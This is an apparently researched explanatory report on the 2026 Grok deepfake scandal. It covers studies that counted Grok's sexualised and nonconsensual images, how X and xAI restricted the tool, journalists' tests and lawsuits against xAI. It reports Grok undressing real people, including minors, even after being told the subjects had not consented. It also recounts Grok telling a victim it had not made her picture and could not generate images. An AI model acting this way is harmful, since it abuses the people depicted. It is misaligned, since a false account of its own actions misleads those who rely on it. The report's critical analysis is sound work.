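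Later writers often missed these distinctions. The Independent's *‘Abusive’ AI undressing trend is taking over X* (2026) reported that more than half of AI images on X showed people "with their clothes digitally removed", although Bouchaud had recorded only what people were wearing in the finished images. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an online incident monitor entry with AI-generated text, calls all 3 million of CCDH's images non-consensual. Fontana and colleagues write that CCDH estimated millions of sexualised images "of real people", although they are careful about this in their own research. AI Forensics misdescribed its own data in a policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), which describes the 50,000 messages to Grok that Bouchaud collected alongside the images as 50,000 requests for images, when Bouchaud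 had found only that at least a quarter of them were.

The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reported that Grok had created child sexual abuse material (CSAM) every 41 seconds. But some of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample may not legally be CSAM. They include children in bikinis, among them a girl whose before-school selfie a user had asked Grok to alter. Musk said on 14 January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. That could be true without contradicting CCDH, because its definition of a sexualised image doesn't require nudity. Many countries' laws against CSAM don't require it either. On 15 January, 29% of the images of children in the sample were still on X.

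Counting only sexualised images also leaves out some of the abuse. AI Forensics argues in its brief that removing a Muslim woman's hijab can do the same kind of harm, and Bouchaud found users who had Grok put a teenager in an SS uniform or give her a disability as an insult. The January totals include such edits only if the image was also sexualised.

### The separate website and app

All these totals cover what the Grok account posted on X. Even xAI could not give a reliable number of harmful deepfakes for Grok's private website and app.

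Researchers have therefore had to rely on what they could recover. AI Forensics reviewed about 800 items from the standalone service. Wired reported on 7 January that almost a tenth of them, or up to 80, appeared to involve very young people in sexual activity, some of it photorealistic. These items were far more explicit than most of what CCDH counted on X. AI Forensics also examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok for its brief, and the overwhelming majority of this material showed nudity or sexual activity. The group reported images of suspected minors to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organisation that handles reports of CSAM.

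Neither collection is enough to estimate the total. People may be more likely to share a link to a pornographic image than to a picture of a landscape, so recovered links probably exaggerate the sexual share. Nobody outside the company knows how many images the service made. The findings do show that the January totals for X leave out some of Grok's worst output.

### The Delft study

Fontana and colleagues, the Delft researchers, came closer to counting nonconsensual images because they examined each request together with the picture Grok returned. In late 2025 they had asked X for data under a provision of the DSA that lets researchers request publicly available material, and X declined. They then collected the data through ten accounts of their own, and they acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules. At random times each day, each account opened the page that lists Grok's replies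 and saved the latest conversations, usually about twenty. From 19 February to 27 March 2026 they collected 2,039,067 conversations, which approximate a random sample of Grok's public activity.

Grok had made an image in 51,477 of these conversations. The media in 1,436 of them could no longer be retrieved, perhaps because users had deleted it or X had taken it down, which left 50,041 to analyse. If X was removing the worst images, the study would undercount them.

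Qwen3.5 classified 2,643 of them as cases where the user had explicitly requested an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. One person reviewed all 2,643 and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. The researchers used a single reviewer to limit how many people had to see the material, so the final number depends on one person's judgement.

To test the model, three of the researchers independently labelled 200 conversations, half of which it had flagged. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.725 for the request and 0.736 for Grok's compliance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Judged against their majority labels, the model identified 98.5% of the requests and 98.3% of the cases of compliance.

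Those rates are less reassuring than they look because they come from a sample in which half the conversations were flagged, compared with about 5% in the full set. They are roughly what one would expect if the model had missed one conversation. If that conversation was a real case from the hundred unflagged ones, it would represent about 470 of the 47,398 that nobody reviewed, and the true share would be about 4%. One conversation is too little evidence to correct the estimate, but it suggests that 3% is more likely to be too low than too high, at least by the researchers' own definition.

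Consent was harder to establish. The researchers could not check who was behind an account, so they used the wording of the request as a rough guide. In 57 conversations the user wrote as though they were the person in the picture, and in 1,469 they referred to someone else. Leaving out the 57 gives 2.94%, the lower end of the study's range. Either classification could be wrong, because a user can pretend to be the woman in a photograph or write about another person who has agreed. But only a great many such agreements would change the overall picture, and nothing in the study suggests there were any.

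### Who asked, and whom they targeted

Many users obtained intimate images from Grok, but a small number accounted for a large share of the cases. Of the 19,998 users who asked Grok for an image in the Delft sample, 839, or 4.2%, obtained at least one confirmed intimate image. The 170 who did so more than once accounted for 857 of the 1,526 cases, or 56.2%. The nine most active accounted for 309 cases, an average of 34 each. If X had banned every user after their first case in the sample, and none had returned under another name, the bans would have prevented 687 cases, nearly half the total, but the 839 first cases would still have happened.

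In Bouchaud's January sample, only 30% of requesters' profile pictures showed a face. Software classed 83% of those faces as male, though people don't always use pictures of themselves.

The targets were mostly women in every sample. In the Delft conversations, 80.9% of the people targeted looked feminine and 19.1% masculine, close to the split Bouchaud found among people in minimal attire. *Grok'd*, a quick analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience of 1,625 abusive requests from 7 January, found that 72% concerned images of women, and that 98% of those were sexualised. Fontana and colleagues found that 85.9% of conversations targeted one person, 11.6% targeted two, and the rest targeted three or more.

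It is much less clear how many targets were famous. Qwen3.5 sorted them into content creators (25.1%), celebrities (23.9%), private individuals (22.7%), adult content creators (6.2%), politicians (5.3%) and others (16.7%). Two researchers checked 200 of its labels and found that it got the public role right only 52% of the time, compared with 99.5% for apparent gender. The researchers also often disagreed with each other, especially about whether someone was a private individual or a small-time creator, which is hard to tell from a photograph and a profile.

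Fontana and colleagues consider 22.7% a conservative figure for private individuals because the model may have placed some of them in other groups. But it may also have labelled some little-known performers as private. The study shows that people with no public role were targeted, though its percentage for them deserves little weight. The names are somewhat more reliable, with an accuracy of 84.9%. An American singer and an American actress appeared most often, in 28 conversations each. Donald Trump appeared in 20, and Musk was also among the most frequent targets.

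### Why 3% is not a fall from 65%

The Delft study's 3% and CCDH's 65% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the problem shrank by more than nine-tenths. CCDH counted every photorealistic image of someone in revealing clothes, whatever the user had asked for. The Delft researchers counted conversations rather than images, and required an explicit request, a real person and a picture that complied. Their test would have given a figure below 65% for Grok's output in early January, though nobody knows how far below.

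The users had changed too. Before the study began, X had limited the Grok account's image tools to paying subscribers and announced restrictions on edits of real people. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the images before the paywall and nearly all of them afterwards. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before these changes, and say they cannot tell whether abuse rose, fell or stayed the same. It continued throughout their study period, with a daily share mostly in the low single digits, above 4% on several days and slightly above 6% on one.

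They also can't say how many such images Grok posted in total, because they don't know what fraction of its conversations they captured. The 1,526 cases amount to a minimum of 41 a day over 37 days.

AI Forensics' samples of images on X provide a better comparison. About half of the images from 25 December to 1 January showed minimal attire, but by 13 and 14 January the share had fallen below 10%.

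## What did Musk's companies change, and did the changes work?

X and xAI restricted Grok in several steps between January and October 2026. The January steps probably greatly reduced the number of sexualised images that Grok posted publicly. They did much less to limit the images people could make in private, and journalists were still getting Grok to undress people weeks later.

Each change applied to only some versions of Grok, which many headlines overlooked.

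| Date in 2026 | Change | Where it applied | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January | Only paying subscribers can request images | The Grok account's public replies | The "Edit image" button, the Grok tab in X, and the Grok website and app |
| 14 January | Nobody can edit pictures to put real people in revealing clothing | The Grok account | Private versions of Grok |
| 14 January | Nobody can generate real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothes where that is illegal | The Grok account and Grok inside X | Other countries, and the Grok website and app |
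| By 19 March | Only paying subscribers can use Grok Imagine | The Grok website and app | Anyone willing to pay |
| By 14 October | Users with British internet addresses can't view, make or share pornography | The Grok app | Other countries, and pictures that are revealing but not pornographic |

### The paywall

When the Grok account admitted to "lapses in safeguards" on 2 January, X announced no new limit on what users could ask for. Any unannounced changes xAI made that weekend seem to have had little effect, since Oh counted 6,700 images an hour on 5 and 6 January.

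The first limit came late on Thursday 8 January, US time (Friday in Europe). Free users who tagged the Grok account received a notice that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers", with a link to subscribe.

Hart's article for The Verge, *No, Grok hasn't paywalled its deepfake image feature*, showed that free users could still edit pictures, although the notice implied that they no longer could at all. The Verge's journalists used free accounts to test the Grok website, the app and the Grok tab inside X. Grok readily made various images for them, including a full nudification and a picture of Musk in a bikini. The "Edit image" button still worked too. Hart doesn't say how many attempts they made, so the test shows that these routes were open but not how often Grok refused.

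Other outlets reached the same conclusion. NewsNation's *Grok still pumps out deepfakes despite new X restriction* described the button as a loophole, and Ars Technica's *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing* confirmed that it worked without a subscription. Ars Technica also noted that pictures made this way did not appear in the public feed.

The British prime minister's spokesperson said the paywall turned making unlawful images into "a premium service" and was "insulting to victims of misogyny and sexual violence". Victims and other politicians raised similar objections (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* treated the paywall as an attempt to sell subscriptions.

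xAI's stated reason was to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. There is something in this, since a paying user leaves a billing record that may help the police or a court to identify them. But Hart's main criticism stands: X had limited who could use the tool, while Google and OpenAI limit what their tools will do.

The paywall may still have greatly reduced the number of images in the public replies. Verified users, who are mostly paying subscribers, had made only 22% of the account's images beforehand. If they had carried on as before and nobody else had subscribed, the account's output would have dropped from about 490,000 images a day to about 108,000. Some free users surely did subscribe, and others could switch to the button or the app, but nobody has published how many did either.

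### The ban of 14 January

By the following Wednesday, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened its investigation. California's attorney general announced another investigation that day. Musk had until then presented the dispute as an attempt to censor X and argued that its systems were trained not to break local laws, according to Social Media Today.

X's safety team then announced the two restrictions dated 14 January in the table. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes the wording. The ban on editing real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis" covered every user, including subscribers, but only on "the Grok account". The geoblock, a restriction based on the user's location, also covered "Grok in X", but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Neither restriction's wording mentioned the separate website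 and app. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X also promised to remove posts containing nonconsensual nudity or child sexual abuse.

To apply the geoblock, X had to work out where such pictures were illegal, which isn't easy because many laws on intimate images were written with nudity in mind. It is also unclear whether X counted the "Edit image" button as part of "Grok in X", because clicking it took users to Grok's website.

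Regulators responded cautiously. On 15 January, Ofcom (2026) called the measures "a welcome development", but it described them as steps X "has said" it took and kept its investigation open. The European Commission promised to assess whether the measures protected people in practice.

AI Forensics found far fewer images of people in minimal attire on 13 and 14 January than at New Year, which is the best evidence of an improvement. Most of the later sample must predate the announcement, so the announcement can't explain the fall. It is fairly likely that X tightened Grok before telling the public, since the Commission had already taken note of "additional measures" when X published its statement. The paywall may also have driven away the users most interested in undressing people, or the craze may have been fading. The samples can't distinguish between these explanations.

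The ban did not stop all such edits. The cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed in February and March happened in public on the Grok account, where X had said no user could get this kind of picture.

### What testers found afterwards

Within days, *Wired* was reporting that the ban had not solved the problem, in an article called *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed*.

The companies also made promises to individual governments. The Philippines lifted a short-lived block on 21 January after xAI committed to removing certain tools. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, citing new safety measures.

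On Monday 26 January, reporters at the American broadcaster CBS found that Grok would still undress people without their consent, both in the standalone app and for verified X users in Britain, the United States and the European Union, according to CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent*. The result in the app didn't contradict X's statement, which had never covered the app. The result on X is more damaging. If the reporters used the Grok account, the worldwide ban had failed. If they used another version of Grok inside X, either the geoblock had failed in Britain and the EU, or X had decided that the pictures were legal there.

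Only the Reuters test, published on 3 February, gives a success rate. In some prompts, the reporters told Grok that the person in the photograph had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* adds that Grok complied even after reporters told it that the photographs showed abuse victims.

Based on the counts that Malwarebytes gives, Grok produced sexualised images for 82% of 55 prompts in the first round and 67% of 43 in the second. With so few prompts, the drop could easily be due to chance, and it could also reflect differences between the prompts, so it isn't good evidence of steady improvement. The percentages also don't show how often Grok produces such images in ordinary use, because the reporters chose their prompts to see where it would refuse.

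These results are compatible with the fall that AI Forensics found, because AI Forensics sampled what the Grok account posted in public, where X had concentrated its restrictions, while Reuters tested what the chatbot would make on request. By early February, far fewer people were likely to come across such a picture on X, but someone who wanted one could still get it quite easily.

This doesn't prove that the users who disappeared from the public threads moved to the app. Proving that would require following the same users across both services, or at least counting harmful images from the app before and after January, and even xAI can't reliably provide those counts. It seems very likely that some users moved elsewhere, since the alternatives were free and took no more effort, but the number is unknown.

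### Musk's defence

Musk said on 14 January, before X announced the ban, that he was aware of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. He also challenged users to break Grok's image moderation. Huo reported for the American broadcaster NPR that several quickly did. Musk blamed lapses on "adversarial hacking", which was consistent with the policy X had announced ten days earlier of punishing users who made illegal content.

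The policy has some merit. People who ask a chatbot to undress a stranger are responsible for what they do, and effective bans on first offenders would have prevented nearly half the cases in the Delft sample. xAI has also sued a user, and in November X was still blaming people who evade its safeguards.

But a suspension comes after Grok has made the picture and, on its public account, posted it. The policy also covers only illegal content, which leaves out many of the bikini pictures in countries where an image must show nudity to be illegal.

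Hacking explains even less, since the Reuters reporters got pictures while openly stating that the subjects had not agreed. The ban is further evidence against Musk's explanation, because it prohibited a kind of edit that Grok had been making for anyone who asked. If the trouble had come only from people defeating the safeguards, X could have repaired them without adding a rule about bikinis.

X made some progress in removing images already posted. By 15 January, 71% of the images of children in CCDH's sample were no longer on X, though X may not have removed all of them itself. The other 29% were still up a day after X promised to remove child sexual abuse material, but some of them may not have been illegal.

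### Pressure on Apple and Google

Apple and Google could have removed Grok from their app stores without Musk's agreement, which would have made it harder to get. On 15 January a coalition called Get Grok Gone delivered letters asking them to do so. It argued that xAI's restrictions were inadequate, and that Apple and Google were profiting from nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material that their own policies prohibited. Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ben Ray Luján and Ed Markey, also wrote to the two companies' chief executives, asking them to remove X and Grok for violating the stores' terms.

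The apps seem to have remained available despite the campaign. CBS was using the Grok app eleven days after the coalition's letters, xAI put the app's image generator behind a paywall in March, and British restrictions on it followed later in the year. Apple or Google may have privately pressed xAI for some of these changes, but this can't be determined from the dates alone.

Removing the apps from the stores would have had a limited effect, because people could still have used X and Grok through a web browser. The threat of removal would have mattered more, since a social network depends heavily on phones. But the threat was rather weak, because both stores were carrying dozens of undressing apps that month and so had not been enforcing their rules strictly even against much smaller developers.

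### From March to October

By 19 March xAI had restricted Grok Imagine on the website and app to subscribers of SuperGrok, its paid plan. About ten weeks after Hart's article, this closed the free route that The Verge had used on those services in January. The restriction presumably put off casual users, as the first paywall had, but subscribers could still ask for the same pictures. Its effect on abuse can't be measured without the figures that xAI says it doesn't have. The Delft data can't be used instead, because they cover only the public account, which had required a subscription since January.

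In June, *Wired* found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still hosted on Grok's own service. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) repeated the findings on 12 June. Hosting such images is a different failure from generating them, because some could have been made before the restrictions. It is also harder to excuse, because xAI has time to search the files on its own servers, but has only seconds to interpret a request and a photograph when blocking a new image. Software also recognises celebrities more easily than private individuals.

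The latest restrictions became public on 14 October, when Ofcom published an update on its investigation. According to *Contenuti illegali su X*, an article on the Italian site Punto Informatico, X's owner had blocked people with British internet addresses from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content through the Grok app. It notes that users can avoid the block with a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

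A more basic limitation is that the block depends on the user's location rather than who is in the picture, so someone in France or the United States could still use the app to make a pornographic image of a British woman. The block also applies to pornography in general, whether or not the person shown consented. It therefore stops lawful adult material but may allow a picture that undresses a real person down to her underwear. It should still reduce the most explicit abuse by users in Britain.

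The same update described a change to X's age checks, which had sometimes let unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that the gap appeared only under specific conditions and was "not directly related" to the reports about Grok that led to the investigation. X fixed the gap immediately after Ofcom raised it.

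The News International's October article *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) mentions a Reuters finding that Grok was still producing sexualised images without consent. The description matches the February test rather than a new one, so the finding is too old to show whether the October restrictions work.

Ofcom has also done its own testing. In February it announced an audit of X and of Grok on X, to run through March using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Unlike the journalists, Ofcom can legally require X to provide information, so it could compare its testers' findings with the company's account of its safeguards. The audit did not cover the standalone Grok service, where outsiders know least about the restrictions' effects.

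## Can the people depicted make the company pay?

They might be able to, but no reported ruling has yet ordered xAI to pay anyone shown in one of Grok's pictures. People have sued in New York, California and London. By early December 2026, the reported American rulings had mostly settled which court should hear a case and whether plaintiffs could stay anonymous. None had decided whether a picture from Grok is the speech of the user who asked for it or something xAI made itself. This matters because websites in the United States are normally immune from claims over what their users post.

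### Whose speech is the picture?

The immunity comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user uploads a fake nude to X, the woman in it can sue the user but generally not X, even if X knew about the picture and left it up.

A company can use this defence only if it runs an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the information comes from somebody else. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as a source of it. A user and a company can therefore both be sources of the same picture, in which case the company would lose its immunity.

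xAI says that users generated the pictures, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, an article for Social Media Today. During the surge, a pro-Musk account on X wrote that criticising Grok was "like blaming a pen for writing something bad". Gizmodo notes that Musk replied to the post by repeating his warning to users.

The comparison has some legal support. In a 2008 case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, the federal appeals court that covers California held that a website helps develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. xAI could argue that everything wrongful came from the user, who picked the woman and the photograph and asked for her to be undressed without her permission, and that Grok only carried out the instruction.

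But the user supplied only a sentence and a photograph of a clothed woman. Grok generated the body, and on X its own account then posted the image. Unlike a pen, Grok can also refuse a request, and X said in November that Grok's protections are meant to block requests for explicit images of real people.

The lawyers in one class action also argue that xAI chose what Grok would allow. They quote Grok's published instructions, which placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless instructions outside its core policies specified otherwise. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the file they cite contains instructions for one of Grok's chat models, and the lawyers don't show that it governed picture edits on X. They also acknowledge that a separate instruction prohibited CSAM.

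Section 230 seems unlikely to cover the pictures that the Grok account posted publicly, because xAI's software both made and published them. The defence is stronger where a user worked hard to defeat the safeguards in the private app and then posted the picture elsewhere. X should also keep its ordinary immunity for copies that users uploaded themselves. During a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law doesn't protect AI-generated content, but remarks at a hearing don't bind courts.

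Two other rulings from 2026 show how much a Section 230 defence depends on the facts. In May a federal judge in California rejected the defence in Judge v. Academia. *TOS Formation Fails, and So Does Section 230* (Goldman, 2026) compares the case with suits against yearbook and people-finder sites, which typically use people's names or pictures to sell subscriptions. In September another California judge dismissed a suit that accused Google of falsely advertising its app store as safe when it was full of scam apps. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that Section 230 barred the claims, though the plaintiffs may revise them. Google had not made the scam apps, which is an important difference from Grok.

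### One photograph and eleven claims

Plaintiffs can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over how a company designed its product. In 2021 the same appeals court let parents sue Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. The parents claimed that Snap had designed a dangerous product, and their claim didn't depend on anything a user had posted.

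Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) takes this approach with Grok. The law firm filed it on 23 January in the federal court in San José, California, for a woman it calls Jane Doe. On 2 January she posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X. She woke the next day to find that Grok had made a version showing her in a revealing bikini and posted it publicly without marking it as fake.

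Doe reported the picture to X, which refused to remove it. She kept reporting it several times a day, and X took it down on the third day, after more than 100 people had seen it. She also complained to Grok, which replied that it hadn't made the picture and couldn't generate images. She missed about five hours of work without pay while trying to get the picture removed and telling people it wasn't real. She was afraid that her employer would see it and think she had posted it herself.

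Even if she proves all this, she must meet a separate test for each of her eleven claims. The table gives simplified versions of the usual California tests.

| Claim | What she must prove | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | Grok's design harmed her, and its risks outweigh its benefits | The court must accept that Grok is a product, and her harm is mostly distress rather than physical injury |
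| Manufacturing defect | Grok departed from what xAI intended | xAI may have intended to allow such pictures |
| Negligence | xAI owed her a duty of care, broke it and so harmed her | A user deliberately asked for the picture |
| Public nuisance | xAI unreasonably interfered with a right the whole public shares, and harmed her in a special way | Control over one's own picture looks like an individual right |
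| Appropriation of likeness | xAI used her identity for its own benefit without her consent | She must connect her picture with a benefit to xAI |
| California's likeness statute | xAI knowingly used her likeness in a product or to sell one | Software made the picture, and probably no employee knew about it |
| Defamation | xAI published a false statement of fact that hurt her reputation | Anyone who saw the user's request would know the picture was fake |
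| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | xAI behaved outrageously and meant to cause severe distress, or recklessly ignored the risk | xAI did not direct its conduct at her in particular |
| Intrusion into private affairs | xAI intruded, in a highly offensive way, on something she reasonably expected to be private | She had published the original, and Grok invented the body |
| Privacy under California's constitution | xAI seriously invaded a privacy interest that the law protects | She lives in South Carolina, so the court must first decide that California law applies |
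| Unfair competition | xAI did business unlawfully or unfairly, and she lost money or property because of it | Her only clear financial loss is a few hours' pay |

Design defect and negligence look like Doe's best claims. Berger Montague lists safeguards xAI could have used, including filtering requests, checking finished pictures and preventing Grok from posting altered photographs in public. Doe only has to show that better safeguards would probably have stopped the pictures of her. The firm claims that any one of several safeguards would have prevented the pictures, which is too strong because rival companies' filters miss some requests. The Reuters test should still help her, because three rival chatbots refused every prompt in it. She can also show that xAI had reason to expect the harm, since 404 Media had reported the same kind of edits eight months earlier.

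She also faults xAI for not letting Grok delete its own posts when the person in a picture asks. This argument is more likely to fail under Section 230, because deciding whether to remove content is part of a publisher's role.

The likeness claims depend on whether xAI used people's likenesses to make money. Berger Montague argues that free access from 24 December to 8 January worked like a free trial, in which people learned what Grok could do before xAI charged them for it. That may well describe how xAI benefited overall, but it doesn't show that xAI used Doe's picture to sell anything. Some courts apply Section 230's exception for intellectual property to state laws on likeness, but the appeals court covering California limits it to federal law, so it probably won't help her there.

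California's likeness statute sets minimum damages of $750 per person, whatever the actual loss. The complaint says only that the class contains hundreds of people, but the real number could be far higher. For 100,000 people, the minimum would be $75 million. The lawyers also want punitive damages, a share of xAI's revenue, and an order making xAI identify the people in the pictures and pay them.

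### Ashley St. Clair and the Texas clause

St. Clair sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January. Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports that she accused the company of harassment. She alleged that Grok had altered real photographs of her, some from her childhood, to show her naked, and that xAI did not remove the pictures when she asked. The case moved to federal court almost immediately, according to *Filed* (2026) by her lawyers at C.A. Goldberg.

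Within days, a federal judge refused her first request, for an emergency order against xAI, but told the company to explain why the court shouldn't grant one later. Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026) reports that the judge also asked why the case shouldn't go to Texas.

X's terms of service require users to bring disputes in particular Texas courts. xAI sued St. Clair there for breach of contract, arguing that she had broken the terms by suing in New York. She told Fortune that this was "really just ridiculous", because her case concerned pictures made of her without her consent, not her own use of X. In April she asked the Texas court to dismiss xAI's suit, which she called "jurisdictional bullying" (Curley, 2026, *XAI's Suit Is 'Jurisdictional Bullying,' Musk Child's Mom Says*).

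On 23 June the New York court enforced the clause. St. Clair had conceded that she had seen the terms, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). She asked a federal appeals court to intervene, but the New York judge refused to delay the transfer because St. Clair had not shown that she was likely to succeed. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reported that decision on 8 July. On 10 August xAI asked the Texas court to let its own suit against her proceed, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

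Eric Goldman, the law professor who wrote about the Academia case, accused X of "a form of judge shopping" in KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). Companies usually choose courts near their offices, he said, but X's headquarters in Bastrop are outside the district it chose. Reed O'Connor, the judge in xAI's suit against St. Clair, has handled other cases involving Musk's companies and reported owning Tesla stock in 2023. X did not tell KQED why it chose those courts.

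Because of the clause, a woman with an X account may have to sue in Texas, while a woman who has never used X hasn't agreed to the clause and can sue elsewhere over the same kind of picture.

### The class action in San José

Doe's case had four plaintiffs by July 2026. A woman from Ohio says Grok posted at least six altered pictures of her in two days, and a man from New Jersey found two made from a shirtless photograph of himself. The fourth plaintiff alleges that a relative used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a child. Nobody shared those images on X, so she can't base her claim on the Grok account publishing them. The private app therefore matters in these suits, although the original complaint was mainly about X.

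xAI tried to make the plaintiffs use their real names. Its lawyers argued that, with the picture itself under seal, there was "nothing inherently stigmatizing" about revealing that someone had made it, according to *xAI Asks Court to Strip Alleged Grok Deepfake Nudes Victims of Anonymity*. On 30 July the judge let them keep their pseudonyms. Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, reports that he found their fears of threats and retaliation reasonable. Those fears are easy to understand, since users had responded to Samantha Smith's complaint about one picture by asking Grok for more.

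xAI also asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to move the case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. It said that the three plaintiffs who used X had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice of new terms and kept using their accounts. It also pointed out that three judges in the same district had already enforced X's clause. KQED reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers objected to terms that had changed in the middle of the lawsuit. They also said that the New Jersey man had joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later versions.

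Such an argument failed in the same courthouse in August, when Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused to send Skaggs v. X.AI to Texas. The case is a class action about the privacy of what people type into Grok. xAI had put the notice of its terms at the bottom of the sign-up page, below empty space, in grey text with white links on a black background. xAI called this "a prominent banner", but Freeman held that it was not noticeable enough to bind the user. Goldman writes in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* that everyone agreed the case would have moved if the user had accepted the terms. The ruling is consistent with St. Clair's defeat, because St. Clair admitted having seen the terms.

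On 28 September Pitts refused xAI's requests to pause the suit and to transfer it, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. The case therefore continues in California. This is the plaintiffs' most useful victory so far, though the ruling did not decide whether xAI is liable. No reported ruling has sent one of these suits to private arbitration, and the disputed clauses concern which court should hear a case.

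The plaintiffs still need the court to approve the class. Pitts would have to find that the cases have enough in common to decide together. Questions about Grok's design are the same for everyone, but consent, distress and damage to reputation vary from person to person.

### Pictures of children and the training data

The three Tennessee teenagers who sued in California in March say that a Grok user altered pictures of them without their knowledge. The pictures included school photographs and, for one teenager, a yearbook picture and a homecoming picture, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. The teenagers want damages and an order stopping Grok from making such images. xAI again responds that users made the images.

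The case now appears to include new plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI, which also develops image generators. *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026), a page from Lieff Cabraser, a law firm suing xAI, mentions an amended class complaint that adds them. One new plaintiff, Jane Doe 5, was 14 in a photograph from her eighth-grade graduation. The firm says an adult relative of a classmate used Grok to turn the photograph into CSAM and sent it to other offenders.

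These plaintiffs avoid some of the difficulties that Doe faces in San José, because nobody can seriously argue that sexual pictures of a 14-year-old are harmless or that she might have consented. But their cases may be harder if the person responsible used the private app and distributed the images himself. xAI would then have made the images without publishing them, and the plaintiffs would have to rely more heavily on Grok's design and on what xAI should have foreseen.

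On 11 November Hutchinson described three cases against xAI, drawing on a Bloomberg report. One is the Tennessee suit. In another, a Wisconsin woman says someone used Grok to make explicit images from her middle-school graduation photograph, taken when she was 14. Her account is so close to Jane Doe 5's that the two women may be the same person. There would then be fewer separate suits than there appear to be.

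In the remaining case, reported in September, a Californian survivor of child sexual abuse has filed a national class action alleging that xAI trained Grok on images of her being raped as a preschooler. She is suing over what xAI put into the model, so it's much harder for the company to blame a user's request. Section 230 should also matter less, because training a model differs from publishing what somebody else has posted.

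She has to show that images of her were in the training data, but only xAI is likely to have complete records of that data. Researchers have found known CSAM in one large public dataset, which makes an allegation like hers plausible but doesn't establish what xAI used. Unless the court dismisses the case early, her lawyers can ask for the records. xAI denies responsibility.

### Jess Asato's claim in London

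The Labour MP Jess Asato sued xAI in the High Court in London on 3 June over fake sexualised images of her that she says people made with Grok. Her claim is for misuse of private information. Section 230 is an American law and gives xAI no defence in that court.

An English court first asks whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy. If she did, it weighs her privacy against the other side's freedom of expression. xAI might argue that a fake picture reveals no private information because the body isn't hers, but English judges have held that information can be private even if it is false. As for freedom of expression, few people would see much value in publishing a fake sexual picture of an MP. The harder issue is probably whether xAI misused the information or only the user did. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the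 case as a test of whether a developer is responsible for what its users make. No ruling on it has been reported.

### xAI's suit against a user

On 14 July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man in a federal court in Texas, alleging that he had broken its terms of service by using Grok to generate CSAM. Police had arrested him earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI is seeking unspecified damages and a permanent court order against him. Stanciuc says this is thought to be the first time an AI company has sued a user over what the company's own system produced.

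xAI says the man engineered his requests to defeat Grok's safeguards. The suit therefore puts into legal form what Musk has said since January, that responsibility lies with the person who types the request. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) draws attention to the awkward timing in its title. But the suit doesn't contradict xAI's defence elsewhere, and if the allegations are true the man plainly deserves blame.

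However, winning would do little to protect xAI from claims by the people in the pictures. More than one party can be liable for the same harm, and a court could find both that a user acted criminally and that xAI had made it too easy to do so. Many users in January had asked for the images without bypassing any safeguard.

The suit also depends on the man having accepted xAI's terms. He could make the argument that succeeded in Skaggs. However, a Texas court need not follow a California court, and he may have signed up through a different screen.

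If xAI wants users to bear responsibility, it has to help the authorities find them. It sends reports of AI-generated CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but the center has said these reports almost always lack key information. According to Harrison Dupré, this makes more than 90% of them useless.

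## What can American states and federal law do?

American states can sue Musk's companies over their public statements about Grok's safety and over its design. Virginia, Oregon and the city of Baltimore have done so. Federal law is narrower. The Take It Down Act of 2025 covers people who publish intimate images without consent and platforms that fail to remove them, but its definition of "intimate" leaves out most pictures of people in bikinis. No reported ruling has yet found that X or xAI broke any of these laws.

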